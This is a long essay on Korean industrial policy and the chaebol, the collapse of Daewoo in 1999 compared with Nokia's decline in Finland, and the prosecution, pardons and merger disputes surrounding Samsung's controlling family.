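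Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) is the classic argument that the state was in charge. She argued that the government subsidised the chaebol but demanded performance in return, mainly exports, and so avoided rent-seeking, the pursuit of government favours as a source of income. Peter Evans argued in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) that officials needed close ties to industry, because without the information these supplied they would plan blindly. To keep companies from capturing them, officials also had to belong to a professional civil service, recruited on merit and loyal to its own institution.

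Kang rejects the view that the state was insulated. He reports that politicians in the 1960s expected a kickback of 10 to 20 percent on a loan. Borrowers could afford it, since a 15 percent kickback cost much less than a year's interest in the curb market, where the rate in 1964 was 61.4 percent. That year nine chaebol received 38 percent of all bank lending, and each had family members in powerful positions in the ruling party or the bureaucracy. Park used the kickbacks to run his party and buy votes.

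Kang argues that this did not ruin the economy because state and business were "mutual hostages". The thirty largest chaebol had debts averaging 366 percent of their equity in the 1970s. For a group with that ratio and equity of 100, a rise of 5 percentage points in its interest rate would have cost 18 a year, and a refusal to renew its loans would have bankrupted it. But the state owned the banks that had lent the money, and the twenty largest groups produced almost 15 percent of the economy outside agriculture by 1975. Each side could hurt the other badly, so neither took everything. Kang contrasts this with the Philippines, where wealthy families plundered the state and were later plundered by it under Ferdinand Marcos.

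A stalled power-plant project shows the leverage the chaebol had over the government. By the end of 1978 Hyundai had spent $200 million on a machinery plant and needed another $200 million to finish it. The government wanted to merge the project with its competitors. Hyundai asked for support and privileges and received almost all of them, but the merger still failed. Kang quotes the political scientist Byung-sun Choi, who argued that control over credit had weakened the government, because businessmen knew that cutting off their credit would hurt the regime more than it hurt them.

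The accounts conflict less than they seem to, and Kang describes his argument as complementing Amsden's. Park chose the industries, and Lane finds no sign that lobbying by heavy industry influenced his choice. A single owner who defied Park or Chun could lose everything. The chaebol had the stronger bargaining position when the government wanted many of them to accept a loss at once, or when one of them had half-built something the country needed.

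### What the industry drive achieved

Lane used difference-in-differences to estimate the effects of the drive, comparing the targeted manufacturing industries with the others from 1967 to 1986. The two groups grew at similar rates before 1973, so he attributes the gap that opened afterwards to the policy. Output in the targeted industries rose 128 percent more than in the others, and output per worker rose about 17 percent more. With a coarser division into industries, his output estimate is about 77 percent. Targeted products were also about 11 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets, mostly after the drive had ended.

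The other industries did not shrink, and Lane finds no evidence that the drive took investment away from them. Comparisons with the same industries in other countries gave similar results, which makes a worldwide boom in heavy industry a less likely explanation. The evidence on efficiency is weaker. In the 1980s, plants in the targeted industries produced between 0 and 6 percent more than others from the same labour and capital, depending on the measure.

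Choi and Levchenko followed individual firms for much longer. They collected the reports on every approved foreign loan from the national archives and made use of the drive's focus on the south-east as well as on certain industries. A firm that received twice as much subsidised credit in the 1970s had 8.3 percentage points more sales growth between 1982 and 2009, or about 0.3 points a year. This held after they allowed for chaebol membership. In their model, firms learn by producing but cannot borrow enough to produce at the best scale, and the subsidies ease that borrowing limit. They calculate that Korean welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive, though that figure depends on the model far more than the sales result does.

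*The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin, 2021) finds that targeted plants became more productive but that capital and labour went increasingly to the wrong plants. If an extra 100 of capital would produce 30 a year in one plant and 10 in another, lending it to the second wastes 20 a year. This misallocation was bad enough that the targeted industries and regions as a whole gained no productivity relative to the rest. NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* discusses this study alongside Choi and Levchenko's. Choi and Levchenko reply that their model already counts such losses, because it includes the actual firms that did and did not receive loans.

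All three studies measure what happened to industries, firms or plants that received support. None directly tests Amsden's claim, which would require comparing firms that lost their loans over poor exports with similar firms that kept them. Kang's claim that connections influenced the lending would explain the misallocation, but planners acting in good faith could also have picked the wrong plants.

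### How the state lost its hold

Park's system worked best when the chaebol were small and got most of their money from the state, and its success ended both conditions. The five largest chaebol raised their share of the economy outside agriculture from 5.1 percent in 1973 to 7.1 percent in 1975. Bureaucrats preferred to lend to groups that had already completed large projects, because a failed loan to an unknown firm looked like bribery, so the large groups got more credit and grew further. Kang argues that the chaebol expanded partly to become too large to abandon. As they grew, fewer rivals could have absorbed one of them the way others had absorbed Kukje.

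The chaebol also came to depend less on state credit. After Park's death the government withdrew most of the incentives for heavy industry, ended the special rates on policy loans and, in 1981 and 1983, loosened its control of the banks. The chaebol bought or founded insurers and short-term finance companies, sold bonds and later borrowed abroad themselves. State banks had destroyed Kukje in weeks by refusing it credit, but a large group could now turn to other lenders. Lim and Hahm (2016) place the financial system of these years between a developmental state and a market economy. The government had given up much of its power to cut off a group's credit, but lenders still expected it to rescue a failing group, and the chaebol kept borrowing on that expectation until the crisis of 1997.

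## When a champion collapses: Daewoo and Nokia

Daewoo was the largest group to borrow on that expectation and fail. It overtook Samsung in 1998 to become Korea's second-largest chaebol by assets, but in August 1999 it had to ask its creditors for a restructuring. Nokia, the Finnish maker of mobile phones, lost its main business because customers around the world bought other companies' phones. The Korean government had far more control over what happened to its champion than the Finnish government did, because Daewoo's problem was debt, most of which it owed in Korea.

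### How an unpromised rescue paid for expansion

Kim Woo-choong founded Daewoo in 1967 as a textile trader. According to World Socialist Web Site (1999), a Trotskyist publication, Daewoo grew by buying bankrupt state-owned companies cheaply. In 1989, losses at its shipyard threatened the whole group, and the government gave it emergency loans. The article argues that Daewoo kept borrowing because it expected the government to rescue it again.

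Lee (2011), in *The Korean Financial Crisis of 1997*, finds the same habit throughout Korean business. He was finance minister from March 1998 to May 1999, so he is partly defending his own policies. No Korean bank had failed before 1997, and banks cared mainly about whether a borrower had collateral or was large. He describes the chaebol's bet as "heads I win, tails the government loses".

Suppose a group wants to build a factory for 100, using 20 of its own money and 80 from a bank. The factory is equally likely to be worth 150 or 40, so it is worth 95 on average and should not be built. Ignoring interest, the group gains 50 if the factory succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, an average gain of 15. The bank recovers its 80 if the factory succeeds and only 40 if it fails, an average loss of 20. To break even, a careful bank would demand 120 if the factory succeeds, and the group would drop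 the project. A bank that expects the state to cover its losses asks for only 80, and the group builds the factory.

Affiliates of the same chaebol also guaranteed each other's debts. A weak company could borrow on the strength of a healthy one, so the group could put off closing it. But the guarantees also meant that one failure could bring down the others. At the end of 1997 Korean manufacturers had debts of 396 percent of their equity. Equity was a fifth of their assets, so a fall of a fifth in asset values would have wiped out their equity. American manufacturers could have absorbed a fall of almost two-fifths.

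### The crisis of 1997

Korea's foreign debt rose from $62.9 billion in 1992 to $163.4 billion in 1996, and the public sector owed only $6.1 billion of it. Banks had borrowed much of the money for short periods and lent it for longer ones. In 1996 the merchant banks, which mostly lent to companies, had $12 billion of short-term foreign debt and only $800 million of short-term loans abroad, so they depended on foreign lenders to keep renewing that debt.

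The Hanbo group, a steel maker, went bankrupt early in 1997. Over the year 62 listed companies went bankrupt, compared with six in 1996. In late October foreign banks began to call in their loans. *Corporate Debt Resolution and the Role of Foreign Capital* (Sohn 2002) puts Korea's short-term foreign debts at more than six times its foreign reserves, so the central bank could not repay the loans on behalf of Korean banks.

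The government turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which approved a rescue loan in early December. In return, Korea had to deal with its insolvent lenders and open its financial markets further. The government suspended nine merchant banks on 2 December and five more on 10 December, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and eventually revoked the licences of 16. This showed that the state would not save every lender.

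### How Daewoo kept borrowing until 1999

Many creditors still believed that the state would save the largest chaebol. By mid-1998 banks were lending less to large companies, but the five largest groups were selling more bonds and commercial paper (short-term company debt). Investment trusts, which pooled the savings of households and companies, bought much of this debt. The chaebol owned some of the trusts, and the five largest groups' share of the trust business rose from 6.2 percent in March 1997 to 31.6 percent two years later.

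In July 1998 the financial regulator tried to close this route by limiting the commercial paper of any one chaebol to 5 percent of a trust's assets. But Euromoney's *Korea* reports that Seoul Investment Trust, in which Daewoo's securities company held 24.5 percent, turned out to have 18 percent of its assets in Daewoo debt. It held 840 billion won of Daewoo's commercial paper and 2 trillion won of its bonds, and the new limit did not cover bonds.

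Kim used the borrowed money to expand while other groups were cutting back. In April 1998 Daewoo took over Ssangyong Motor. The sales of Daewoo Corporation, the group's main company, grew by 54 percent that year to 13 trillion won, but its own foreign subsidiaries had not paid about 9 trillion of this. Kim was also chairman of the Federation of Korean Industries, so the government was negotiating chaebol reform with the head of the group that most needed it.

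By mid-1999 Daewoo's debts were 588 percent of its equity, above its own target of 512 percent. Credit-rating firms downgraded it in April and May, and several investment trusts refused to renew their loans. For some weeks three of its financial affiliates borrowed overnight to keep it funded. On 19 July Kim offered creditors shares and property worth about 10 trillion won as security. They bought 4 trillion won of new commercial paper and extended the term of another 12.4 trillion won of debt. Within weeks Daewoo was again unable to pay its bills, and on 26 August it applied for a workout, a restructuring that creditors run outside the courts.

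Accountants then found that the twelve Daewoo companies in the workout had assets of 59.8 trillion won and debts of 89 trillion won, roughly $75 billion. Their books two months earlier had shown assets of 91.9 trillion won and debts of 77.8 trillion, which left equity of 14.1 trillion. In reality their debts exceeded their assets by 29.2 trillion. Because their equity was negative, the debt-to-equity ratio that regulators were watching was meaningless.

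### Who paid for Daewoo

Domestic lenders had 57 trillion won of claims on the Daewoo companies, excluding two of the group's finance companies. Lee gives the government's November 1999 estimate of how much of this the workouts would have to restructure.

| Lender | Claims on Daewoo (trillion won) | Debt to restructure (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| Investment trusts | 18.6 | 10.4 |
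| Seoul Guarantee Insurance | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Merchant banks | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Insurers and securities firms | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Others | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Total | 57.0 | 31.2 |

Creditors took shares in exchange for some of their loans and cut or postponed the interest on others, so they did not lose all of the restructured debt. Shareholders did worse, because creditors cancelled the existing shares at seven of the companies.

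Savers in the investment trusts got most of their money back. To prevent a run, the government set rules that let savers withdraw 50 percent of the money their funds had put into Daewoo within 90 days, or 95 percent if they waited more than 180 days. Daewoo's assets covered only about 67 percent of its debts, and the trusts and the brokers that had sold the funds absorbed part of the shortfall. Two large trusts without a controlling shareholder needed 3 trillion won of new capital, of which the government and state banks provided 2.8 trillion. FinanceAsia's *Seoul's latest default* describes the treatment of the trusts' Daewoo debt as a default by the government.

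Companies that had nothing to do with Daewoo also paid more to borrow. Interest rates on corporate bonds rose from 7.85 percent on 7 July to 10.8 percent on 17 September, and the government had banks and insurers set up a fund of about 20 trillion won to buy bonds. The state refused to save Daewoo's owner but spent heavily to protect the financial system from Daewoo's debts.

Kim left Korea in October 1999 and did not return until 2005. In 2006 a court convicted him of accounting fraud, embezzlement and other crimes and sentenced him to ten years in prison, which an appeal court cut to eight and a half. President Roh Moo-hyun pardoned him at the end of 2007. The courts had also ordered him to forfeit almost 18 trillion won, but the state collected almost none of it.

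### What the government imposed on the chaebol

Daewoo collapsed during a reform programme that President Kim Dae-jung had agreed with the chaebol in early 1998. The five largest groups had to give up weak businesses, cut their debts to less than 200 percent of their equity by the end of 1999, and end guarantees between affiliates by March 2000. The next 59 groups negotiated workouts with their banks where necessary.

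All four surviving groups got below the ceiling in time. Hyundai ended 1999 with a debt ratio of 181 percent, LG 184, Samsung 163 and SK 161. They sold factories and subsidiaries, brought in foreign investors and issued shares in a rising stock market. But some of the improvement was only on paper. Suppose two affiliates each have equity of 100 and debts of 400. If each sells the other new shares worth 100, the payments cancel out, but each now reports equity of 200 and a debt ratio of 200 percent instead of 400. Shareholdings between affiliates of the thirty largest groups rose by 12.2 trillion won from the end of 1998 to April 1999.

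The exchanges of businesses between groups, known as the "Big Deals", worked less well. The government wanted to remove duplicate factories in industries such as car making, which was using 40 to 50 percent of its capacity. But its list of ten industries also included flat screens, whose factories were running at full capacity. The largest proposed swap, of Samsung's car business for Daewoo's electronics business, collapsed in June 1999 because they could not agree on what Samsung Motors was worth. LG did sell its memory-chip business to Hyundai for 2.56 trillion won. Creditors had to rescue the merged company in 2001, but it survived and is now SK Hynix, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

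Workouts suited Daewoo better than bankruptcy. A court would have frozen what Daewoo owed its suppliers, and many of them might then have failed. The courts were also slow. Kia, the car maker, had taken nearly a year to produce a reorganisation plan under court protection. In a workout, the creditors could suspend Daewoo's debts to them while its factories kept running. They postponed payments on 54.5 trillion won of debt for one to five years. According to the Nippon Foundation, accountants recommended splitting the heavy industry company into a shipbuilder, a machinery maker and a remaining company that would keep everything else.

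Most of the major creditors were state institutions or had received public money. The Nippon Foundation lists the lenders that held more than 75 percent of the debt, enough to decide the terms. They include the Korea Development Bank, the state's export-import bank and the state agency that bought bad loans. This gave the state control over the terms, but it also had to find the money. *Asia Business Daily's Only About 30% Recovery Rate of Public Funds* reports that Daewoo's shipyard stayed under the Korea Development Bank for 22 years and absorbed 11.8 trillion won. An attempt to sell it to Hyundai's shipbuilder failed in 2022 because the European Union objected, and the government found a buyer in the Hanwha group in 2023. Daewoo's car business had gone to General Motors much earlier.

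Sohn judges the clean-up a success. By June 2002 the state agency had bought loans with a face value of 105.4 trillion won for 39.4 trillion. It had recovered 27.7 trillion won from loans that had cost it 24.4 trillion. That profit is a poor measure of the total cost, because the lenders had already given up about 63 percent of the loans' face value and the government had recapitalised many of those lenders. Of the 104 companies that entered workouts by the end of 2000, 36 had completed them, 34 were still in them and the other 34 had merged, withdrawn or been expelled.

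The reforms reduced debt and showed that a chaebol could fail, but they also left fewer large groups. Hyundai had bought Kia, and with Daewoo Motor under foreign ownership, Hyundai had no large Korean-owned competitor in cars. Savers moved their money towards the financial companies of the strongest groups, whose share of deposits outside the banks rose from 18.6 percent in March 1997 to 34 percent in March 1999. The state had been able to let Daewoo fail because other companies also made cars, ships and televisions. After the collapse, it had fewer domestic groups to turn to if a surviving group got into trouble.

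### Nokia at its height

Nokia was a conglomerate before it became a telecommunications company in the 1990s. Finland's government helped by funding research and training engineers, but Nokia did not depend on the state for loans. *Nokia*, a study from the Finnish research institute ETLA (Ali-Yrkkö, Paija and colleagues, 2000), found that in 1999, close to its peak, the company accounted for a little more than 4 percent of Finland's GDP, 23 percent of its exports, and about a third of its business research spending. Nokia's 21,000 Finnish employees made up 1.1 percent of the workforce.

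As with Samsung, the export and GDP figures differ because exports include the value of imported parts. Exports were about 40 percent of Finland's GDP, so Nokia's share of them equalled about 9 percent of GDP, more than twice the 4 percent that the company added to the economy. ETLA estimated the 4 percent by assuming that Nokia added as much value per euro of production as the rest of the electronics industry, which would overstate Nokia's contribution if it bought in more of its parts than other firms did.

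Nokia's growth mattered even more than its size. It contributed about 1.5 percentage points to Finland's economic growth in 1999, and ETLA (2012) puts its contribution at a quarter of all growth from 1998 to 2007. In its best years it also paid, by most accounts, more than a fifth of Finland's corporation tax. In the first eight months of 1999, Finnish industrial production rose by 5 percent, but excluding Nokia, it fell by 1 percent.

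### The fall of the phone business

Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and phones running Google's Android followed. Nokia still sold more phones than anyone else, but customers increasingly chose phones for their software and applications, and Nokia's Symbian system could not keep up. In 2011 its chief executive, Stephen Elop, compared Symbian to a burning oil platform in a memo to staff, then adopted Microsoft's phone software instead. The switch failed to win customers back, and in September 2013 Nokia agreed to sell the phone business to Microsoft for $7.2 billion.

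The price Microsoft paid for Nokia's phone business equalled 2.6 percent of Finland's GDP, according to Quartz's *Nokia's sale is a win for the tech-savvy Finns*. The article predicted that the sale would do Finland little harm, since Microsoft planned to keep the Finnish staff and build a data centre in the country. By then those staff made up only 0.2 percent of Finnish employment. But in 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the phone business, and over the next year it cut most of the remaining phone jobs in Finland.

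Production would have moved even without the iPhone. *Nokia and Finland in a Sea of Change* (Ali-Yrkkö 2010) describes a massive shift of electronics manufacturing from Europe and the United States to Asia in the early 2000s. Finland was already getting less value from each phone while Nokia's sales were still growing.

### How much of the lost decade was Nokia's fault

Finland's income per head rose by 55 percent between 1995 and 2007, then fell slightly between 2008 and 2019. nordics.info's *The Unbearable Riskiness of Concentration* attributes this reversal about equally to Nokia's collapse and to the austerity most EU countries adopted in response to the euro crisis.

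A rough calculation suggests that Nokia's decline explains less than half of Finland's shortfall in income. If income per head had grown by a modest 1.5 percent a year from 2008 to 2019, it would have ended about 18 percent higher. Nokia contributed about 4 percent of GDP at its height. If all of that had disappeared and its Finnish suppliers had lost as much again, the total would be 8 of those 18 points. The actual loss was smaller, because Nokia kept its network business and many of its former employees found other work. Nokia's growth would also have slowed at some point. But the calculation leaves out the harm that weaker research did to productivity elsewhere, which could make Nokia's share larger.

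Finland's pulp and paper industry declined at the same time as Nokia. In 1999 electronics made up almost 30 percent of the country's manufacturing exports, and pulp and paper almost a quarter. People then began to read on screens instead of paper, partly on devices that competed with Nokia's. Because Finland's two largest export industries shrank together, neither could take on the workers that the other let go.

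Finland had also raised wages sharply just before the financial crisis. With its own currency, it could have devalued, as it did in the early 1990s, and quickly made its exports cheaper. Inside the euro, it had to hold down wages for years instead. Nokia may have made the wage problem worse. ETLA found that productivity was rising by 25 percent a year in telecommunications equipment but hardly at all in some other industries. Wages that matched average productivity while Nokia was booming became too high for other firms once it shrank. Trade with Russia, an important customer, fell after 2014 because of sanctions and the rouble's collapse.

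The timing is also evidence against blaming Nokia alone. Finland recovered fairly quickly from the 2008 crisis, but its economy shrank by 0.8 percent in 2012. Quartz cites ETLA's finding that Nokia was only a slight drag on the economy that year. Nokia's decline explains why Finland's fall was steeper than its neighbours' better than it explains the slow recovery.

### What softened the fall

Nokia paid severance to departing staff and in 2011 started a programme called Bridge, which gave them training, help finding jobs and grants of up to €25,000 to start a business. Participants founded about 1,000 companies. Public agencies added retraining and start-up funding. According to Quartz, new jobs in software and IT services had more than replaced the losses in hardware manufacturing by 2013, and games companies such as Supercell and Rovio had become new exporters for Finland. This was possible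 because the engineers' skills were useful to other employers, whereas a paper worker in a small mill town had fewer choices.

The company survived through its other main business, selling network equipment to telecoms operators. It bought out Siemens, its partner in that business, in 2013 and took over its French-American competitor Alcatel-Lucent in 2016. Its sales were about €19 billion in 2024, down from €51 billion in 2007. In October 2025 the American chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in Nokia for a stake of about 3 percent, as part of a plan to build AI computing into mobile networks. As of 2026, governments that have excluded Huawei from their networks have few alternatives to Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia is probably harder to replace now than when it sold more phones than anyone else, though Finland's economy depends on it much less.

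### Is there a "Nokia risk"?

nordics.info uses "Nokia risk" for the danger that a small, rich country earns too much of its income from a handful of firms that new technology could displace. Its main parallel is Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, which earned a quarter of the profits of more than 200 large Danish firms between 2011 and 2020. Denmark had a taste of the risk in 2025, when Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and the Danish government cut its growth forecast for the year from 3 to 1.4 percent.

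A large firm's decline can cause a lost decade, but it does not have to. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecoms equipment, cut about half of its staff after the technology crash of 2001, and Sweden's economy kept growing. Sweden had its own currency and several other large exporters, and the world economy soon recovered. Finland had none of these advantages after 2008.

People who make this argument also tend to count the losses from the collapse but not the growth before it. Finland was much richer in 2019 than in 1995, and it would probably not have been better off if Nokia had stayed a maker of rubber boots and cables. A government that had held Nokia back to reduce its dependence on the company would have given up growth without creating another exporter. Finland could protect itself with less loss of growth by not treating the boom as permanent, which meant saving some of the tax revenue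 and setting wages that other industries could pay.

### What each government could do

Seoul had leverage over Daewoo because the group needed loans to survive, and state-controlled lenders could refuse to renew them. Without those loans Daewoo would go bankrupt, but the state could hand its factories to creditors and keep most of them running. The state could choose which of the group's companies to keep, who would own them and which losses the public would cover.

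The Finnish government had no such options. Nokia owed it no debt that it could call in, and no Finnish agency could make people in India or Germany buy Nokia's phones. The government could have bought the phone business instead of letting Microsoft buy it, but it would have owned a company that was losing its customers. Korea's experience with the Daewoo shipyard suggests how expensive that could have become, since the shipyard was expensive even though customers were still ordering ships.

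## Prosecuting, pardoning and protecting Samsung

Other Korean groups could replace Daewoo, but none could replace Samsung. When the state has wanted to punish Samsung, it has mostly prosecuted the family that controls it. Courts convicted the founder's son, Lee Kun-hee, and grandson, Lee Jae-yong, and presidents pardoned them both.

### Charges, sentences and pardons

| Defendant | Charge | Verdict | What happened next |
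|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Kun-hee | Bribing President Roh Tae-woo | 1996: two years, suspended for three | Pardon in 1997 |
| Lee Kun-hee | Tax evasion, later also breach of trust | 2008 and 2009: three years, suspended for five | Pardon in December 2009 |
| Lee Jae-yong | Bribing President Park Geun-hye, embezzlement | August 2017: five years | Shorter, suspended sentence on appeal in February 2018 |
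| Lee Jae-yong | The same charges, after a Supreme Court ruling | January 2021: two and a half years | Parole in August 2021, pardon in August 2022 |
| Lee Jae-yong | Market manipulation and accounting fraud over a merger | February 2024: acquittal | Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in July 2025 |

Lee Kun-hee's second case partly concerned how he had passed control to his children. In 1996 Everland, the group's amusement-park company, issued bonds that buyers could exchange for shares at a very low price. Its existing shareholders, mostly other Samsung companies, declined the bonds, so Lee's children bought them and became the largest owners. In May 2009 the Supreme Court found no crime in this, because the existing shareholders had been offered the bonds first. It did find a crime in a similar deal at Samsung SDS, the group's computing company. The economist Sangin Park reports in ProMarket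 that the court that then reconsidered Lee's sentence accepted his guilt on the SDS charge but left the sentence unchanged.

Four months later President Lee Myung-bak pardoned Lee Kun-hee and nobody else. The government wanted him, as a member of the International Olympic Committee, to help bring the 2018 Winter Games to Pyeongchang. He was chairman of Samsung Electronics again by March 2010.

When a court sentenced Lee Jae-yong to five years in prison in 2017, the columnist Salmon (2017) advised readers not to bet on his serving the time. Less than six months later, in 2018, an appeal court reduced the sentence to two and a half years and suspended it, freeing him. The Supreme Court then ruled that the appeal judges had understated the bribery, and the higher total carried a minimum sentence of five years. Korean judges may halve a minimum sentence for mitigating circumstances, and in 2021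 Lee again received two and a half years, this time without suspension. He spent about 18 months in prison in all.

### How courts sentence chaebol leaders

Such trials usually end in a three-year prison sentence suspended for five years, which Koreans call the "three-five rule". Judges can suspend a sentence only if it is three years or shorter, and for five years at most, so this is the heaviest prison sentence that keeps the defendant out of prison. In 2007 and 2008 the heads of Doosan, Halla, Hyundai Motor and SK all received it.

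Choi, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Too Big to Jail?*, studied managers of listed companies whom prosecutors had charged with embezzlement or breach of duty between 2004 and 2008. According to ProMarket's account of the data, none of the 28 managers from large business groups went to prison, but 19 of the 50 others did. At the same rate, about 11 of the 28 would have gone to prison. At the smaller companies, news of the charges reduced the firm's market value by a quarter on average, and three-quarters of the convicted managers eventually lost their posts, but neither effect occurred at the large groups.

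A later study, *What Constitutes "Too Big to Jail?"* (Choi, Kang and Lee, 2018), found that convicted chaebol defendants received 9.9 percent more suspended sentences than others and prison terms 19 months shorter. The gap remained after allowing for the quality of the defence lawyers, and it was widest for the ten largest groups. Much of it came from cases of illegal dealings between companies in the same group, where judges often accepted that the defendant had acted for the group's sake. For example, an owner who makes a healthy company lend to a failing one can say that he was saving jobs.

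Judges may be lenient because they fear for the economy or because they hope to work for the chaebol later. ProMarket reports that courts typically treat the founding families as too valuable to punish. It also reports that 47 to 67 judges a year left the bench early between 2013 and 2016, and that many went to work for chaebol or their law firms. If judges fear for the economy, a group gets leverage from its size without having to ask for anything, whereas judges thinking of their next job would be using the economy as an excuse. The finding that leniency grows with the size of the group fits both explanations, because the largest groups also have the most legal work to offer.

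The rule has weakened since the period the first study covers. Courts jailed the chairmen of Hanwha in 2012 and SK in 2013. In 2020 ProMarket predicted that Lee Jae-yong would receive another suspended sentence, but the court later sent him back to prison. By then presidents granted clemency more often than judges did.

### The merger of 2015

Lee Kun-hee had a heart attack in May 2014, and his children would owe a very large tax if they inherited his shares. Lee Jae-yong owned about 23 percent of Cheil Industries (formerly Everland) but almost nothing of Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company that owned about 4 percent of Samsung Electronics. By merging Cheil with Samsung C&T, the family could turn its stake in Cheil into control over those Samsung Electronics shares.

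The merger terms determined how much control the family got. Suppose two companies are each worth 100, and a family owns 40 percent of the first and none of the second. If they merge at their true values, the family owns 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. If the terms value the second company at only 50, the family owns 40 out of 150, or almost 27 percent. Its stake is then worth about 53 instead of 40, at the expense of the second company's shareholders.

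In May 2015 the companies announced that Samsung C&T's shareholders would receive 0.35 Cheil shares for each of theirs. Korean law set the ratio from recent share prices, so it depended on the date chosen. The Korean Corporate Governance Service, which advises investors how to vote, objected that Samsung had chosen the worst moment for Samsung C&T's shareholders. Elliott, an American hedge fund, built up a 7.12 percent stake and campaigned against the deal.

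The National Pension Service, which manages the state pension fund, held 11.94 percent. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 69.53 percent. Even if the fund had abstained, the share in favour would have been at most 65.4 percent, so its vote was decisive.

The High Court of England and Wales, in *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP* (2026), reconstructed how the fund came to vote for the merger. On 29 June 2015 President Park told her aides to "take good care of" the fund's voting rights, which they understood as an order to get the merger through. Under the fund's rules, an outside expert committee decided difficult cases, and it had just rejected a similar merger at SK. The health ministry, which oversees the fund, therefore told the chief investment officer, Hong Wan-seon, to have the fund's own staff decide instead.

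The fund's researchers first suggested 0.64 Cheil shares as a fair exchange for one Samsung C&T share. They later cut this to 0.46 and covered the remaining gap with 2 trillion won of expected benefits from the merger. An internal audit found that they had produced the estimate of benefits in four hours by raising their sales forecast until the total was high enough. The fund's investment committee approved the merger by eight votes to four.

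Park later said that she had worried about a foreign hedge fund attacking a leading Korean company. Her aides had foreseen criticism that the government was helping a family keep control at other shareholders' expense. Because Samsung needed the fund's vote and could not replace it, the government could have demanded a better ratio for the fund's savers. Korean courts found that Park instead took bribes from Samsung. The English judge did not decide whether she had given her support in return for them. Parliament impeached her, and she was serving a 20-year sentence when her successor, Moon Jae-in, pardoned her at the end of 2021. The health minister and Hong were each sentenced to two and a half years.

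### Acquittals in Seoul, claims abroad

Prosecutors also charged Lee Jae-yong with manipulating share prices and accounts to push the merger through. All three levels of court acquitted him, ending with the Supreme Court in July 2025. The judges accepted that the merger had served the succession but held that it also had business purposes. They also saw a strong possibility that Samsung's campaign against Elliott had been a normal and lawful defence. That was enough to acquit him, since prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An arbitration tribunal or a civil judge needs less proof, which is why Korea could still owe money over the merger despite his acquittal.

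Elliott and Mason, another American fund, claimed compensation under Korea's free trade agreement with the United States. Mason won in 2024, and Korea failed to overturn the award in Singapore. Financial News' *Government Pays 74.6 Billion Won Compensation to Mason for 'Samsung Merger Opposition'* (2025) reports that the government paid Mason 74.6 billion won, net of withholding tax.

Elliott had sought more than $1 billion from South Korea and won about $48.5 million plus interest. South Korea's Ministry of Justice, in *Korea Prevails in Section 67 Challenge at the English Court* (2026), celebrated the ruling that set this award aside in part. The English judge held that the pension service was not an organ of the state, so its vote did not count as the government's own act. But he also held that the tribunal could rule on the pressure from Park's office and the health ministry, and he sent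 the case back for it to decide whether that pressure had caused Elliott's loss. He did so "with reluctance" and thought Elliott might well be entitled to the same money. In March 2026 the ministry was preparing for Elliott to resubmit its claim, according to *S. Korea, Elliott Dispute Over Samsung Merger Set To Restart* (Simson, 2026).

### Did the economy need its leader?

When Lee Jae-yong left prison on parole in 2021, President Moon's office asked the public to accept the decision as in the national interest and mentioned hopes that he would help with semiconductors and vaccines. President Yoon Suk-yeol's government said it pardoned Lee in 2022 because the country needed to overcome an economic crisis. The pardon also lifted a five-year ban on Lee working for Samsung.

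Samsung's investment rose while Lee Jae-yong was in prison, though it should have fallen if the company could not invest without him. It went from about 25 trillion won in 2016 to 43 trillion in 2017, most of which he spent in prison, and dropped to 29 trillion in 2018, the year of his release. Samsung Electronics' share price rose by about 47 percent in the nine months after his arrest. A worldwide boom in memory chips explains much of this, and managers had planned some of the factories before he was arrested. SK Hynix also made record profits in 2013 and 2014 while SK's chairman was in prison.

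Supporters of clemency can reply that managers run factories well enough but hesitate over large acquisitions and risky investments in new technology, whose results take years to show in the accounts. Samsung agreed to buy the car-electronics maker Harman for $8 billion before Lee's arrest, and bought nothing as large while he was in prison. But it made no purchase of that size in the three years after his pardon either, and in that time SK Hynix overtook it in high-bandwidth memory. Lee's two spells in prison cannot settle whether the company needed him, but they give little support to the claim that it did.

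Six months after Lee Jae-yong's release from prison in 2018, Samsung promised to spend 180 trillion won over three years. Within two weeks of his parole in 2021, it promised 240 trillion. These promises look like a reward to the government for its leniency, but a chip maker has to spend heavily anyway to keep up with its competitors, and governments cannot easily tell how much of the promised spending is new.

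Pardoning owners on economic grounds also gives them less reason to train successors from outside the family, because the more a group depends on one person, the stronger that person's case for a pardon. Choi, Kang and colleagues suggest that managers may expand their companies partly for legal protection.

### Discipline through shareholders

Since 2025 the Korean parliament has tried another approach, giving shareholders more power over the families. Until then, directors owed a duty of loyalty only to the company. In a merger like that of 2015, an unfair ratio moves wealth from some shareholders to others, so directors could argue that the company had lost nothing. An amendment to the Commercial Act in July 2025 extended the duty to shareholders and requires directors to treat them fairly. It also tightened a rule for choosing the audit committee, the directors who check the accounts,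 so that the largest shareholder and its allies can together vote at most 3 percent of the shares.

A second amendment, in August 2025, requires listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won to use cumulative voting if shareholders ask for it. Under ordinary voting, an owner with 51 percent of the votes can fill every seat on a board. Under cumulative voting, each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder can give them all to one candidate. A group needs just over 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes to be sure of one seat out of *n*, or just over a sixth when there are five seats to fill.

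In 2026 parliament also required companies to cancel most of the shares they buy back. A company cannot vote its own shares, but it can sell them to a friendly investor who can. Samsung C&T did this in 2015, selling its own shares to KCC, a building-materials maker that supported the merger. Elliott failed to stop the sale in court.

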